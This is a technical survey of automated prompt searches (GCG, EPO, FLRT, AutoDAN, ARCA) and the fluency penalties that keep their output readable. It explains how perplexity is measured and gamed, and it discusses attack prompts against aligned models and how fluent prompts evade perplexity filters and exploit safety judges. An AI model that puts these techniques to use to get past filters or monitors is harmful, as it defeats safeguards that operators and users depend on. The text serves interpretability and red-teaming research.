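# Fluency constraints when searching for inputs that elicit language model behaviors

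## Why prompt searches produce gibberish

A fluency constraint is a rule or penalty that keeps an automatic search for prompts close to ordinary language. Researchers run these searches on language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to find an input that makes the model produce a chosen output or strongly activates a chosen part of its internals. The searches help them test safety training, audit models for unwanted behavior, and learn what the internal parts respond to. Without a fluency constraint, the searches tend to return strings of word fragments, punctuation and scraps of several languages because of how they score and select candidates. These strings often work, even though no person would type them.

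### The search problem

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them: BERT, which Google published in 2018, has 30,522. BERT fills in blanks, but most current models work from left to right. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, such a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The probability of a longer continuation $y$ is the product of these next-token probabilities, each taking account of everything before it:

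$$p(y_{1:H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{j=1}^{H} p(y_j \mid x_{1:n},\, y_{1:j-1})$$

A prompt search runs against a target model, the model whose behavior or internal feature the researcher wants to elicit. It needs a score $f(t)$ for the elicitation strength of a prompt $t$, meaning how strongly that prompt brings about the wanted effect. The problem is then to find

$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t \in V^{n}} f(t)$$

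where $V$ is the vocabulary and $n$ the number of tokens in the prompt.

If the wanted effect is an output, $f$ can be the log of the probability that the model continues the prompt with that output. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that minimizes the negative of this score and that many later methods extend. If the effect is internal, $f$ is an activation, such as that of a single neuron or an SAE latent. SAE latents are directions that a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), finds in the model's activations. Ideally, each latent represents one concept.

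Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) state the problem more generally in *TROPT*, a software framework for such searches. The searched tokens sit between a fixed beginning and a fixed ending, and the objective sums over several inputs. The formula can also include a term that scores the searched text itself, for example for fluency, but basic GCG omits it.

Nobody can try every prompt, because a vocabulary the size of BERT's allows about $6 \times 10^{53}$ sequences of 12 tokens. One alternative is to run the model over a large body of existing text and keep the passages that score highest. The results are real text, so they are rarely gibberish, but the method can only find what the corpus contains. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) adds that the method struggles to separate features that occur together in the corpus, such as a topic and the language in which people discuss it. Building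 an input from scratch avoids both limits. Researchers had built inputs for image models this way for years, and had encountered the visual equivalent of gibberish.

### Priors for images

Feature visualization means building an input that strongly activates a chosen part of a network, to learn what that part responds to. For an image model, researchers start from random noise, compute how the activation would change with each pixel value, adjust all the pixels slightly to increase the activation, and repeat.

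Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that plain optimization, even with a carefully tuned step size, produces an image full of noise and meaningless fine-grained patterns that the network responds to strongly. They attribute part of the problem to operations that shrink the image inside the network, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they say they do not fully understand the effect. They also see a close relation to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong.

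Readable pictures came from adding a prior, some preference for images that look natural. Olah and colleagues sort the options into families by how much they impose:

- Frequency penalties act on the noise directly. They punish differences between neighboring pixels, or blur the image at each step. Edges are also sharp differences between neighbors, so the penalty weakens real edges along with the noise.
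- Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image by a small random amount before each step. A pattern that works only at one exact alignment of pixels does not survive this.
- Learned priors use a second model, trained on real images, to hold the search near images of that kind. These give the most photorealistic results, but it may then be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the prior.

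They place all of these on one scale. Adversarial examples are at one end, where there is no prior. Looking through a dataset is at the other end, which is as realistic as possible but brings back the misleading correlations that optimization was meant to avoid. A fluency constraint on text belongs near the learned priors, because fluency is usually measured with a model trained on real text.

### Why text is harder

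The image recipe relies on small steps. A pixel can change gradually from green to red, and each intermediate image is a valid input. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, point out that there is no such gradual path from the word "green" to the word "red". A text search therefore has to jump from one token to another.

The jumps also have large effects. Slightly changing one pixel doesn't visibly alter a picture, but replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" reverses the sentence's meaning. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), the source of that example, also shows that changing a single letter can change a model's prediction. Its news classifier, which read text letter by letter, labeled a story about Soweto's 100th birthday as world news with 57% confidence. Changing one letter of the word "mood" switched the label to science and technology,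 with 95% confidence.

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Unlike tokens, embeddings can be changed in small steps, so one could optimize them like pixels and then replace each one with the nearest real token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, using a small model trained on image captions. The optimized embeddings ended up far from any real word. Their average cosine similarity to the closest one was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

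Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured how much activation is lost when the input must be a real word. For each of 924 neurons in BERT, they optimized a free vector in place of a word, then tried every word in the vocabulary in the same position. The free vectors reached an average activation of 42.5, while the best real words averaged 1.28, about 3% as much. The vectors were about 1.3 times as long as the embeddings of those words, so length does not explain the gap.

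Projecting an optimized vector to the nearest word does worse than that 3%, because the nearest word was not the best one for 99.7% of the neurons. The average similarity between an optimized vector and its closest word was only 0.12. For comparison, "sofa" scores 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit" in BERT's embedding space. The optimum lies in a region that contains no words, and the search loses most of its gains when it converts the vector back to a word.

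Poerner and colleagues had more success with a compromise, the Gumbel-softmax trick. The input at each position is a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, and the search gradually forces the weight onto a single word. On their small model, this produced higher activations than the best passages from the corpus. For a neuron involved in predicting the word "race", the best corpus passage was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. Optimization found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with 13.32 (the misspelling comes from the model's vocabulary). The phrase is gibberish, but it shows that the neuron responds to motorbikes as well as horses, which the corpus example did not.

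The trick worked poorly on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started each run from one of the ten most activating sentences in a corpus, but the search often could not get back to the starting activation. Even in a run that succeeded, the sentence soon turned into gibberish. In one failed run, the most activating word was "hands", but the search reduced its weight early, while still working with mixtures of words, and could not recover it later. In another, the neuron responded strongly to "for" but hardly at all to the closest words in embedding space, so a gradual search had no gradient to follow.

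### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The method that worked at scale replaces whole tokens instead of taking small steps. It uses the gradient only to guess which replacements are worth trying, and then tries them. Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced this use of the gradient to fool text classifiers. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used it to write prompts that elicit knowledge from a model, and Zou and colleagues modified that procedure to create GCG.

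Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) give a harmless example in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*. They searched for 12-token prompts after which the open model Pythia-12B would predict "dog" as the next token. Their score was the logit of "dog", the raw number that the model turns into a probability, minus the logit of the strongest rival token. A positive score means that "dog" is the most likely next token. They also rejected any prompt that contained "dog", because the search otherwise tends to repeat the target word. One step of GCG works as follows for a score of this kind.

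**Take the gradient.** Write each token of the current prompt as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the current token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the model's table of embeddings gives the same result as looking the token up, and unlike a lookup, a multiplication has a gradient. One run of the model forward and one pass backward therefore yield a number for every vocabulary token at every position. If position $i$ now holds token $a$, the estimated change in the score from putting $b$ there instead is

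$$\Delta f \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,a}}$$

where $e_{i,b}$ is the entry for token $b$ in the one-hot vector at position $i$. Checking every single-token change exactly would take one forward pass per change, or about 366,000 of them for 12 positions and a vocabulary of BERT's size.

At each position, the search shortlists the tokens with the most promising estimates. The second term of the formula is the same for every candidate at a position, so ranking by the first term is enough.

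The search tests a random sample of replacements from the shortlists. Each replacement gives a copy of the current prompt with one token changed, and the search runs the model on every copy to compute its true score.

**Keep the best.** The copy with the highest true score becomes the current prompt, and the next step begins.

AutoPrompt is otherwise the same, but it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG compares candidates from all positions at once. Zou and colleagues found that this made a surprisingly large difference for the same number of forward passes.

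The test matters because the estimate is rough. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but swapping a whole token is a much larger change. Cardoso and colleagues checked the estimate on 50 SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B. Replacements that raised the activation came almost evenly from all ranks of the shortlist, so a high rank made a token little more likely to help, though the largest improvements clustered near the top. The shortlist thus contains an occasional very good candidate among many indifferent ones, and the forward pass is the only way to distinguish them.

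### Nothing in the loop favors readable text

This procedure chooses tokens using only $f$. It ranks them by the gradient's estimate of their effect on $f$, measures $f$ for the candidates, and compares the results. Whether a new token fits its neighbors matters only if the fit changes $f$. The search will therefore choose a replacement that breaks the grammar over one that preserves it, even if the gain is only a hundredth of a point.

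Some of the prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for "dog" show the effects of such choices. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), extends GCG by keeping prompts at several levels of fluency, so they can be compared side by side. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the prompt is to a language model, and lower values mean more ordinary text. The third column is calculated from the score, because a difference of $d$ between two logits makes one token $e^{d}$ times as probable as the other.

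| Prompt | Score for "dog" | Probability of "dog" relative to its strongest rival | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your` | 0.97 | 2.6 times | 91 |
| `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` | 3.24 | 26 times | 208 |
| `canine not running and shown by 1. >The` | 3.59 | 36 times | 341 |
| `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` | 4.62 | 101 times | 18,840 |

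The second and third prompts differ by one word. Changing "is" to "and" damages the remaining grammar but raises the score by 0.35, so a GCG step comparing the two would select "and". Near the highest scores, small gains come with large increases in perplexity. Another prompt from the same experiment scored 4.57 at a perplexity of 6,718, and the last 0.05 of score came with nearly three times that perplexity. A search that optimizes only the score will always favor the higher-scoring prompt, however much the perplexity increases.

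Searches also produce gibberish because readable sentences are a tiny fraction of all token sequences. A search usually starts from random tokens or a row of punctuation marks. To reach a readable sentence, it would have to replace many tokens with ones that fit together, and the score does not directly reward this.

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, measured how unlike natural language the optimized prompts are. They used GCG to make chat models reproduce a set of toxic sentences and 600 ordinary texts (opening sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines and first lines of corporate emails). For the Wikipedia sentences, GCG succeeded 40% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 66% on the same-sized Vicuna. Measured with LLaMA-2, the optimized prompts were about as improbable as random tokens. Their average perplexity is given as 11.7, against 11.6 for random strings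 and 4.1 for natural prompts. These figures appear to be logarithms, in which case the optimized prompts have roughly 2,000 times the perplexity of natural ones.

The gibberish prompts are not random. Cherepanova and Zou found that prompts meant to elicit Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments such as "wiki", although the word never appeared in the target texts. Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of the successful prompts fail. The search has fitted the tokens closely to one another and to the target model, but not in a way that a reader could follow.

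Gibberish prompts can also work better than plain language. The best prompt that Shin and colleagues' method found for classifying film reviews with RoBERTa adds "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review and has the model fill in the next word. It classified 91.4% of the reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt built on the phrase "this movie was". On LLaMA-2, Cherepanova and Zou's successful gibberish prompts made the target text more probable than a direct request to repeat it did. On Vicuna, the direct request did better for all the ordinary texts, which the researchers suggest may be due to Vicuna's extensive training on users' conversations. GCG returns gibberish even where a plain sentence would work better, because it improves the prompt one token at a time and stops when no single replacement helps.

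### Why researchers want fluent prompts

Researchers who add a fluency constraint do so for three reasons, and which one matters most depends on what the prompt is for.

Interpretability researchers use feature visualization to see what a neuron or latent responds to, but a string of fragments may activate it strongly without giving a human reader any idea what that is. Shin and colleagues list lack of interpretability as a limitation of their prompts. Thompson and colleagues constrain fluency so that a person can make sense of the result.

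Perplexity filters defend against attacks by flagging prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, so they easily catch prompts as improbable as random tokens. Cardoso and colleagues describe evading such filters as a common reason to seek fluency in adversarial research. Thompson and colleagues expect fluent prompts to help red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The remaining reason to require fluency is that fluent prompts resemble real inputs. Language models are trained and used mostly on ordinary text, so a model's response to a string unlike that text may reveal little about its everyday behavior. Olah and colleagues made the same argument for image priors, saying that unconstrained optimization leads to adversarial examples, which have to be avoided to understand how a model works in real life.

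## How fluency is measured and how searches exploit the measure

Nearly every fluency constraint relies on the probabilities that a language model, called the scoring model, assigns to a prompt's tokens. The scoring model may be the target model or a separate one. Ordinary sentences get high probabilities, but so do some unreadable prompts, and a search that optimizes for high probability tends to find those prompts.

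### From token probabilities to perplexity

The cross-entropy of a prompt is the average, over its tokens, of the negative natural log of each token's probability. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{CE}(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_{1:i-1}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(t) = e^{\mathrm{CE}(t)}$$

where PPL is the perplexity. Suppose the scoring model gives the four tokens of a short prompt the probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.4. Their negative logs are 1.61, 0.69, 4.61 and 0.92, which add up to 7.82. Dividing by four gives a cross-entropy of 1.96 and a perplexity of about 7. A model that spread its probability evenly over seven tokens at every position would give the same result.

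The third token accounts for 59% of the total. A single improbable token can therefore give a short prompt a bad score but barely change the score of a long one. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a negative log of 9.2, which adds about 0.8 to the average of a 12-token prompt and less than 0.1 to that of a 100-token prompt.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a common type of language model copies one string confidently at every length, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly even though their perplexity is almost as low. The paper is about choosing between models, but a fluency score also averages over tokens.

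### Choices that change the number

Short prompts tend to have a higher average cross-entropy than long ones, because the first tokens of a text have little or no context before them and are the hardest to predict. Thompson and colleagues found that 12-token slices of the Pile, a large text collection, had a mean cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The mean corresponds to a perplexity of about 40, and a perplexity of 121 is one standard deviation above it. They count prompts of this length as similar to ordinary text if the cross-entropy is below 6, a perplexity of about 400.

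By that measure, the "dog" prompt with a perplexity of 91 is quite ordinary, at 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring one, with a perplexity of 18,840, is 5.6 standard deviations above the mean.

Linguists face the same problem when they use model probabilities to predict which sentences people find acceptable. Rare words cause a further problem, since a correct sentence about an obscure town gets a low probability. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026)) describes a score called SLOR that corrects for both:

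$$\mathrm{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\ln P(s) - \ln P_u(s)}{|s|}$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability of the sentence, $|s|$ is its length, and $P_u(s)$ is the probability it would have if each word appeared independently at its usual frequency. SLOR worked best with older recurrent networks. For later models the same work prefers PenLP, which divides the log probability by a quantity that grows more slowly than the length. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) gives the formula:

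$$\mathrm{PenLP}(s) = \frac{\ln P(s)}{\left(\frac{5+|s|}{5+1}\right)^{0.8}}$$

These corrections help only partly. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) compared several such scores on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The length-normalized ones, SLOR and the mean log probability, did best, but no score had an area under the curve above 0.75, meaning that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. Accuracy was somewhat higher, about 80%, when the two sentences differed only in the relevant detail. A token-replacement search makes this easier kind of comparison, since its candidates differ from the current prompt by one token, while a filter that applies one threshold to all prompts has the harder task of judging unrelated sentences.

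Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B both as the target model and as the model that scores fluency. They report that larger scoring models require more compute but produce prompts that people find easier to understand. In EPO, the target and scoring models must share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because the search combines their gradients for the same tokens.

A prompt can also have lower perplexity on the models that scored it during the search than on other models. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, a method for finding fluent attack prompts, optimized one prompt against three models. Its perplexity was 106 on Vicuna-7B, 123 on Phi-3-mini and 124 on Llama-2-7B, but 242 on Llama-3-8B, which was not used in the search. Some of the difference may come from tokenization. If a text has a total negative log probability of 60, its perplexity is about 20 under a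 model that splits it into 20 tokens and about 55 under one that splits it into 15.

Many searches optimize only a stretch of text attached to a fixed request. Thompson and Sklar note that some earlier work scored the fluency of this text in isolation. They recommend scoring the whole prompt, because the optimized text should also fit its surroundings. Their own fluency score averages over the user's entire message, and the scoring model also receives the system prompt, the instructions that precede that message.

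Scoring the whole prompt together can hide optimized text, because the ordinary text around it lowers the average cross-entropy. If 20 ordinary tokens have a mean cross-entropy of 3 and 10 optimized tokens have a mean of 8, the whole prompt averages 4.7. Its perplexity is about 106, while that of the optimized part is nearly 3,000. Some filters avoid this by scoring short windows of the text separately.

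**Retokenization.** A deployed model usually receives text, which its tokenizer splits into tokens. A search that works directly on tokens might put "foot" next to "ball" where the tokenizer would produce the single token "football". The search has then measured the fluency and strength of a sequence that no user can submit. Thompson and Sklar recommend storing prompts as strings, which also makes it possible to score the same prompt with models that have different tokenizers.

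### Low perplexity without readable text

When Thompson and Sklar added cross-entropy to their objective, perplexity fell as intended, but the prompts still did not read fluently to a human. The search often repeated one token or a short sequence of tokens dozens of times. It also found strings that looked like nonsense but had high probability under the target model. One prompt with both faults had a perplexity of 17.6 on Llama-2-7B.

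Repeating a token lowers a prompt's perplexity because language models give a token a high probability of coming next when it has just appeared several times. Suppose an unreadable 12-token prompt has a cross-entropy of 4, and the search adds 12 more copies of its last token, each with a probability of 0.9. Each copy has a negative log probability of only 0.11, so the average falls to about 2.05 and perplexity drops from 55 to 8, even though the original 12 tokens haven't changed.

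Repetition can lower perplexity even in text that no search produced. In *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022), perplexity fell as the experimenters added more repetition to ordinary text. Using a better scoring model does not seem to remove the effect. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used Llama-3.1-8B to score text from a weaker model whose internals the researchers had altered. The perplexities did not match the coherence of the text, and the researchers suspect that highly repetitive passages caused the mismatch.

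Longer prompts had another fault when the search started from random tokens. Patches of a single language appeared and grew, until one prompt contained adjacent sections of English, French and Japanese. Thompson and Sklar compare this to crystallization. Inside a French patch, a French token is the most predictable choice, so replacing one token at a time makes each patch more consistent but does not merge it with its neighbors. Only the few tokens at the borders are hard to predict, so they have little effect on the average. Starting from an empty or very short prompt, or from existing text, prevented the problem.

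In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) tested whether people agree with model probabilities after a search has optimized against them. They replaced words in natural sentences so that one model's probability fell while another model rated the new sentence at least as likely as the original. For example, "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which the model ELECTRA rated no less likely. They asked 100 native English speakers which sentence of a pair they would be more likely to encounter. People systematically chose the originals, and all nine models predicted their choices worse than chance. The strongest of the nine was GPT-2, so the result does not show how far current models' probabilities differ from human judgments, but the method used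 to find the difference is close to a prompt search.

### Averaging over models and penalizing repetition

Thompson and Sklar would have preferred to have people or a language model judge each candidate, but a search tests far too many for that. They made two changes to the objective instead. To deal with nonsense that one model happens to rate as likely, they average the cross-entropy over $m$ scoring models:

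$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{avg}}(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{CE}_j(t)$$

They expect that a strange string is much less likely to get a high probability from two or three models at once. Two sentences from Golan and colleagues' experiment illustrate this. The scores are log probabilities, so values closer to zero mean more likely text, and the average is calculated from the other two columns.

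| Sentence | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | Average | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can reach his stories on an instant. | −64.92 | −59.98 | −62.45 | 10 of 10 |
| Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope. | −40.45 | −90.87 | −65.66 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-2 alone strongly favors the nonsensical sentence, but the average of the two models favors the one readers preferred. The researchers built this pair to make the models disagree, so it shows how averaging can help, but not how often.

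Averaging does little against repetition, which language models in general find predictable. For this Thompson and Sklar add a separate penalty. If token $v$ occurs $c_v$ times in a prompt of $M$ tokens, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{rep}} = \frac{C_{\text{rep}}}{M}\sum_{v}(c_v - 1)^{1.5}$$

where the sum covers every distinct token in the prompt and $C_{\text{rep}}$ sets the strength. A token that appears once adds nothing to the sum. One that appears twice adds 1, five times adds 8, and ten times adds 27. The exponent of 1.5 makes each further repetition more expensive than the last, to offset the fact that each one is also easier to predict.

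They set $C_{\text{rep}}$ to 1.8 times the weight on cross-entropy. A first repetition then improves the objective only if it lowers the prompt's total negative log probability by more than 1.8. If nothing else changes, the repeated token must be at least six times as probable as the token it replaces.

The penalty treats all tokens alike, so it penalizes five uses of "the" in a normal paragraph as much as five copies of a meaningless fragment. Thompson and Sklar acknowledge that it penalizes common words too heavily, and suggest correcting for how often each token normally occurs.

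The researchers used neither penalty in the single-model experiments that produced their highest attack success rates. Those prompts often repeated tokens, even though their average perplexity was about 33 on Llama-2-7B. The researchers used both penalties for the prompt they optimized against three models. It is mostly a long run of English words with little punctuation and loose grammar, and they say they are unsure what to make of it. The penalties removed the obvious repetition but did not produce text that a person would plausibly write.

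Other researchers build repetition into the fluency score itself. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes a Fluency-Diversity Rate for judging explanations written by AI systems:

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \frac{(\mathrm{Dist}_2)^2}{\ln \mathrm{PPL}}$$

$\mathrm{Dist}_2$ is the share of adjacent word pairs that are distinct, and $\ln \mathrm{PPL}$ is the cross-entropy. A text with no repeated pairs and a perplexity of 20 scores 0.33. A text with only half its pairs distinct scores 0.16, even with a perplexity of 5. The score therefore falls for both gibberish and repetition.

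### How well cross-entropy matches human ratings

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favorable evidence for cross-entropy as a measure of fluency. It tests methods that rewrite text to activate an SAE latent or change a model's behavior. In one test, a method rewrites a sentence in a short story so that the model predicts a different word later on. Five people rated the fluency of 80 such sentences, 20 each from GPT-4o, EPO and two extensions of EPO, on a scale from 0 to 5.

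The raters agreed closely, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Graham and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is a good proxy for fluency "in our setting".

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0 between perplexity and fluency. The researchers used instructions, extra training or changes to internal activations to push models toward a topic, then studied the text the models wrote. A large language model rated fluency, and a separate model supplied the perplexities. The researchers compared averages for 48 combinations of model and method.

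Perplexity was an unreliable measure of fluency, too low for some repetitive text and too high for some original text. One model, pushed toward the topic of carrots, kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. Another model, trained to write about socks and asked to describe a sound, produced "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which is fluent but has higher perplexity because it is original.

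The two results are compatible. The *ContextBench* sample ranged from token-search output to sentences written by GPT-4o, and cross-entropy separates disjointed text from normal prose well. Its passages were also short, which left little room for long repetition. In Macocco and colleagues' data, repetition was a common fault, and the worst text got the best perplexity scores. A search under a fluency penalty can start with disjointed text, which scores poorly, and move to repetitive text as it exploits the score.

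In the study by Macocco and colleagues, the best simple predictor of fluency was the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, with a correlation of 0.81. They suggest using it as an additional objective when developing ways to control models. However, the ratio could not replace perplexity in a prompt search, because a string of random tokens has few repeats and would get a nearly perfect ratio.

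Graham and colleagues exclude both extremes by reporting each method's strongest result with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human-written text. Text that scores below 3 often repeats a word, and text that scores above 9 is clearly not fluent. These limits correspond to perplexities of about 20 and 8,100.

*Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) independently supports a lower limit on perplexity. Human-written reference texts had a perplexity of 23.7 on GPT-2, while Mistral-7B's rewrites of AI-generated text into a human style scored 9.0. So text can be much more predictable than human writing without being repetitive, although the researchers caution that differences in register may explain part of the gap.

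The upper limit on cross-entropy excludes typical gibberish, since none of GCG's prompts for the story task met it, but it is still loose. One of Thompson and colleagues' "dog" prompts has pieces of computer code in the middle and a cross-entropy of 8.8 on Pythia-12B, and it would pass if the benchmark's scoring model rated it similarly. Graham and colleagues themselves call cross-entropy an imperfect measure that favors generic sentences and repetition and depends on the scoring model.

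### Language models as judges

Newer studies often ask a language model to rate fluency directly, which avoids some of these faults. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), GPT-4o mini rates text from 1 to 100, with instructions to ignore whether the answer is correct and to look for meaningless repetition, garbled fragments and mixed languages, the faults that Thompson and Sklar found in prompts with low perplexity. When a judge compares two texts, their order can affect the result, so *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) has its judge read every pair in both orders and pools the scores.

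Macocco and colleagues checked their judge by rating about 1,200 texts for fluency themselves, on a scale from 0 to 2, without knowing which method had produced each one. Their scores matched the judge's in 85% of cases. After correcting for chance, the agreement was 0.62 (1 is perfect), which is usually considered substantial.

A judge can also show how little a fluency penalty has achieved. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) searched for questions that would lead a small Llama model to a given answer, such as "Roger Federer". It ran GCG from random tokens, with and without a fluency penalty, and compared it with the paper's own method, which samples questions with the help of a language model.

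A judge scored the grammar of each question from 0 to 1. GCG's scores were most often around 0.4 to 0.5, and the penalty raised them only slightly. Even with the penalty, one GCG search for Federer returned "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". The sampling method's scores clustered between 0.9 and 1. The judge's instructions named the methods being compared, which could have biased the scores, but the examples show the same difference.

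A grammatical prompt is not necessarily useful to a researcher. Cardoso and colleagues had three people rate how clearly prompts showed what an SAE latent responds to, and adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings.

These studies use judges to assess finished text, but a search that optimized for a judge's score could learn to exploit the judge too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges that decide whether a model's response to an attack is harmful, and found that they performed close to chance in adversarial settings. Human raters did not find the responses more harmful as the attacks ran longer, and the researchers suggest that the searches may have been exploiting quirks of the judge instead.

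## Adding a fluency penalty to token replacement

The most direct way to make a token-replacement search prefer fluent text is to subtract from the score a penalty for unpredictable tokens. No single penalty weight suits every target, and the penalty has little effect unless the search proposes some fluent candidates.

### The combined objective

For a prompt $t$ with elicitation strength $f(t)$ and cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}(t)$, the penalized objective is

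$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(t)$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the unconstrained search. Otherwise $\lambda$ works as an exchange rate: it is the amount of elicitation strength the search will give up to lower the cross-entropy by 1, which divides the perplexity by about 2.7. Suppose $f$ is a difference between two logits, as in the "dog" example. With $\lambda = 1$, a replacement that doubles the perplexity has to raise the score by more than 0.69, the natural log of 2. With $\lambda = 10$ it has to raise the score by more than 6.9.

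The effect of a given penalty weight depends on the scale of $f$. Thompson and colleagues chose their weights for scores of about the same size as the cross-entropy, and warn that other targets need different weights or rescaling. Cardoso and colleagues found that SAE latents in later layers of Gemma 2 2B tend to have much higher peak activations than those in early layers, so a penalty that dominates the search in an early layer may hardly matter in a later one.

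Some methods penalize the total negative log probability of the prompt instead of the average. To search for questions that lead to a given answer, Nando Tezoh and colleagues add the log probability of the question to that of the answer, with no separate weight. For their ten-token questions, this is the same as setting $\lambda$ to 10 in the formula above.

### Shortlisting and ranking

A GCG step uses gradients to shortlist replacements and then runs the model on a sample of them to find the best. The penalty can apply at either stage or both.

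A fluency penalty is easy to add to the ranking step. If the target model also scores fluency, the forward pass that measures $f$ also gives the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens, so the cross-entropy takes almost no extra compute. But a penalty applied only at this step can only favor the more fluent candidates already on the shortlist. Suppose 40 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 would fit the sentence at some position, and the shortlist contains 500 tokens chosen by gradient without regard to fluency. If fit and gradient are unrelated, the shortlist will contain 0.4 fitting tokens on average. Often it will contain none, and then the step can't produce a readable prompt at any penalty weight.

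Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed this problem while developing *AutoDAN*, a method for finding readable attack prompts. When they shortlisted tokens by the target's gradient alone, almost none of the candidates were readable. A shortlist based only on the language model's predictions was readable but did little to elicit the target. Using both the gradient and the predictions produced some candidates that were readable and helped elicit the target.

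In a comparison experiment, adding a fluency penalty to only the ranking stage of GCG reduced the average perplexity of the optimized text from 287,884 to 1,143 on Vicuna-7B, from 615,979 to 287 on Guanaco-7B, and from 8,603 to 484 on Pythia-12B. These reductions are large, but all three averages remained above 126, the median for ordinary user prompts. The figures do not show how much of the remaining gap comes from the shortlist rather than from other limits of the search.

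Putting fluency into the shortlist takes more care, because a token affects the cross-entropy in two ways. It has a probability of its own, given the tokens before it, and it changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. If the search puts token $v$ at position $i$ of an $n$-token prompt, then

$$n\,\mathrm{CE} = \text{const} - \ln p(v \mid t_{1:i-1}) - \sum_{j>i} \ln p(t_j \mid t_{1:i-1}, v, t_{i+1:j-1})$$

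where the constant covers the tokens before position $i$, which do not change. A single forward pass gives the first logarithm exactly for every token in the vocabulary, since predicting the next token is what the model does. Computing the sum exactly would take a separate pass for each $v$, so the search has to estimate it from a gradient. A gradient taken only through the model's inputs captures the effect on later tokens and misses the token's own probability. At the last position there are no later tokens, so that gradient is zero.

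### Auditing with a perplexity term

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, identified this gap in the gradient and designed a search algorithm, ARCA, to account for it. They wanted to find surprising behavior before a model is released, so ARCA can search for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ together. The auditor writes a score $\phi(x, o)$ that is high for the behavior of interest, such as a French prompt followed by an English output. The output must also be what the model would produce by choosing the most probable token at every step.

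That last condition is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient. ARCA replaces it with the log probability of the output:

$$\max_{x,\,o}\; \phi(x, o) + \lambda_{\text{out}} \ln p(o \mid x)$$

The replacement works because a probable output usually satisfies the condition. If $p(o \mid x)$ is above 0.5, every token in the output has a probability above 0.5, so no other token can be more probable at that position. Jones and colleagues found that much lower probabilities were often enough.

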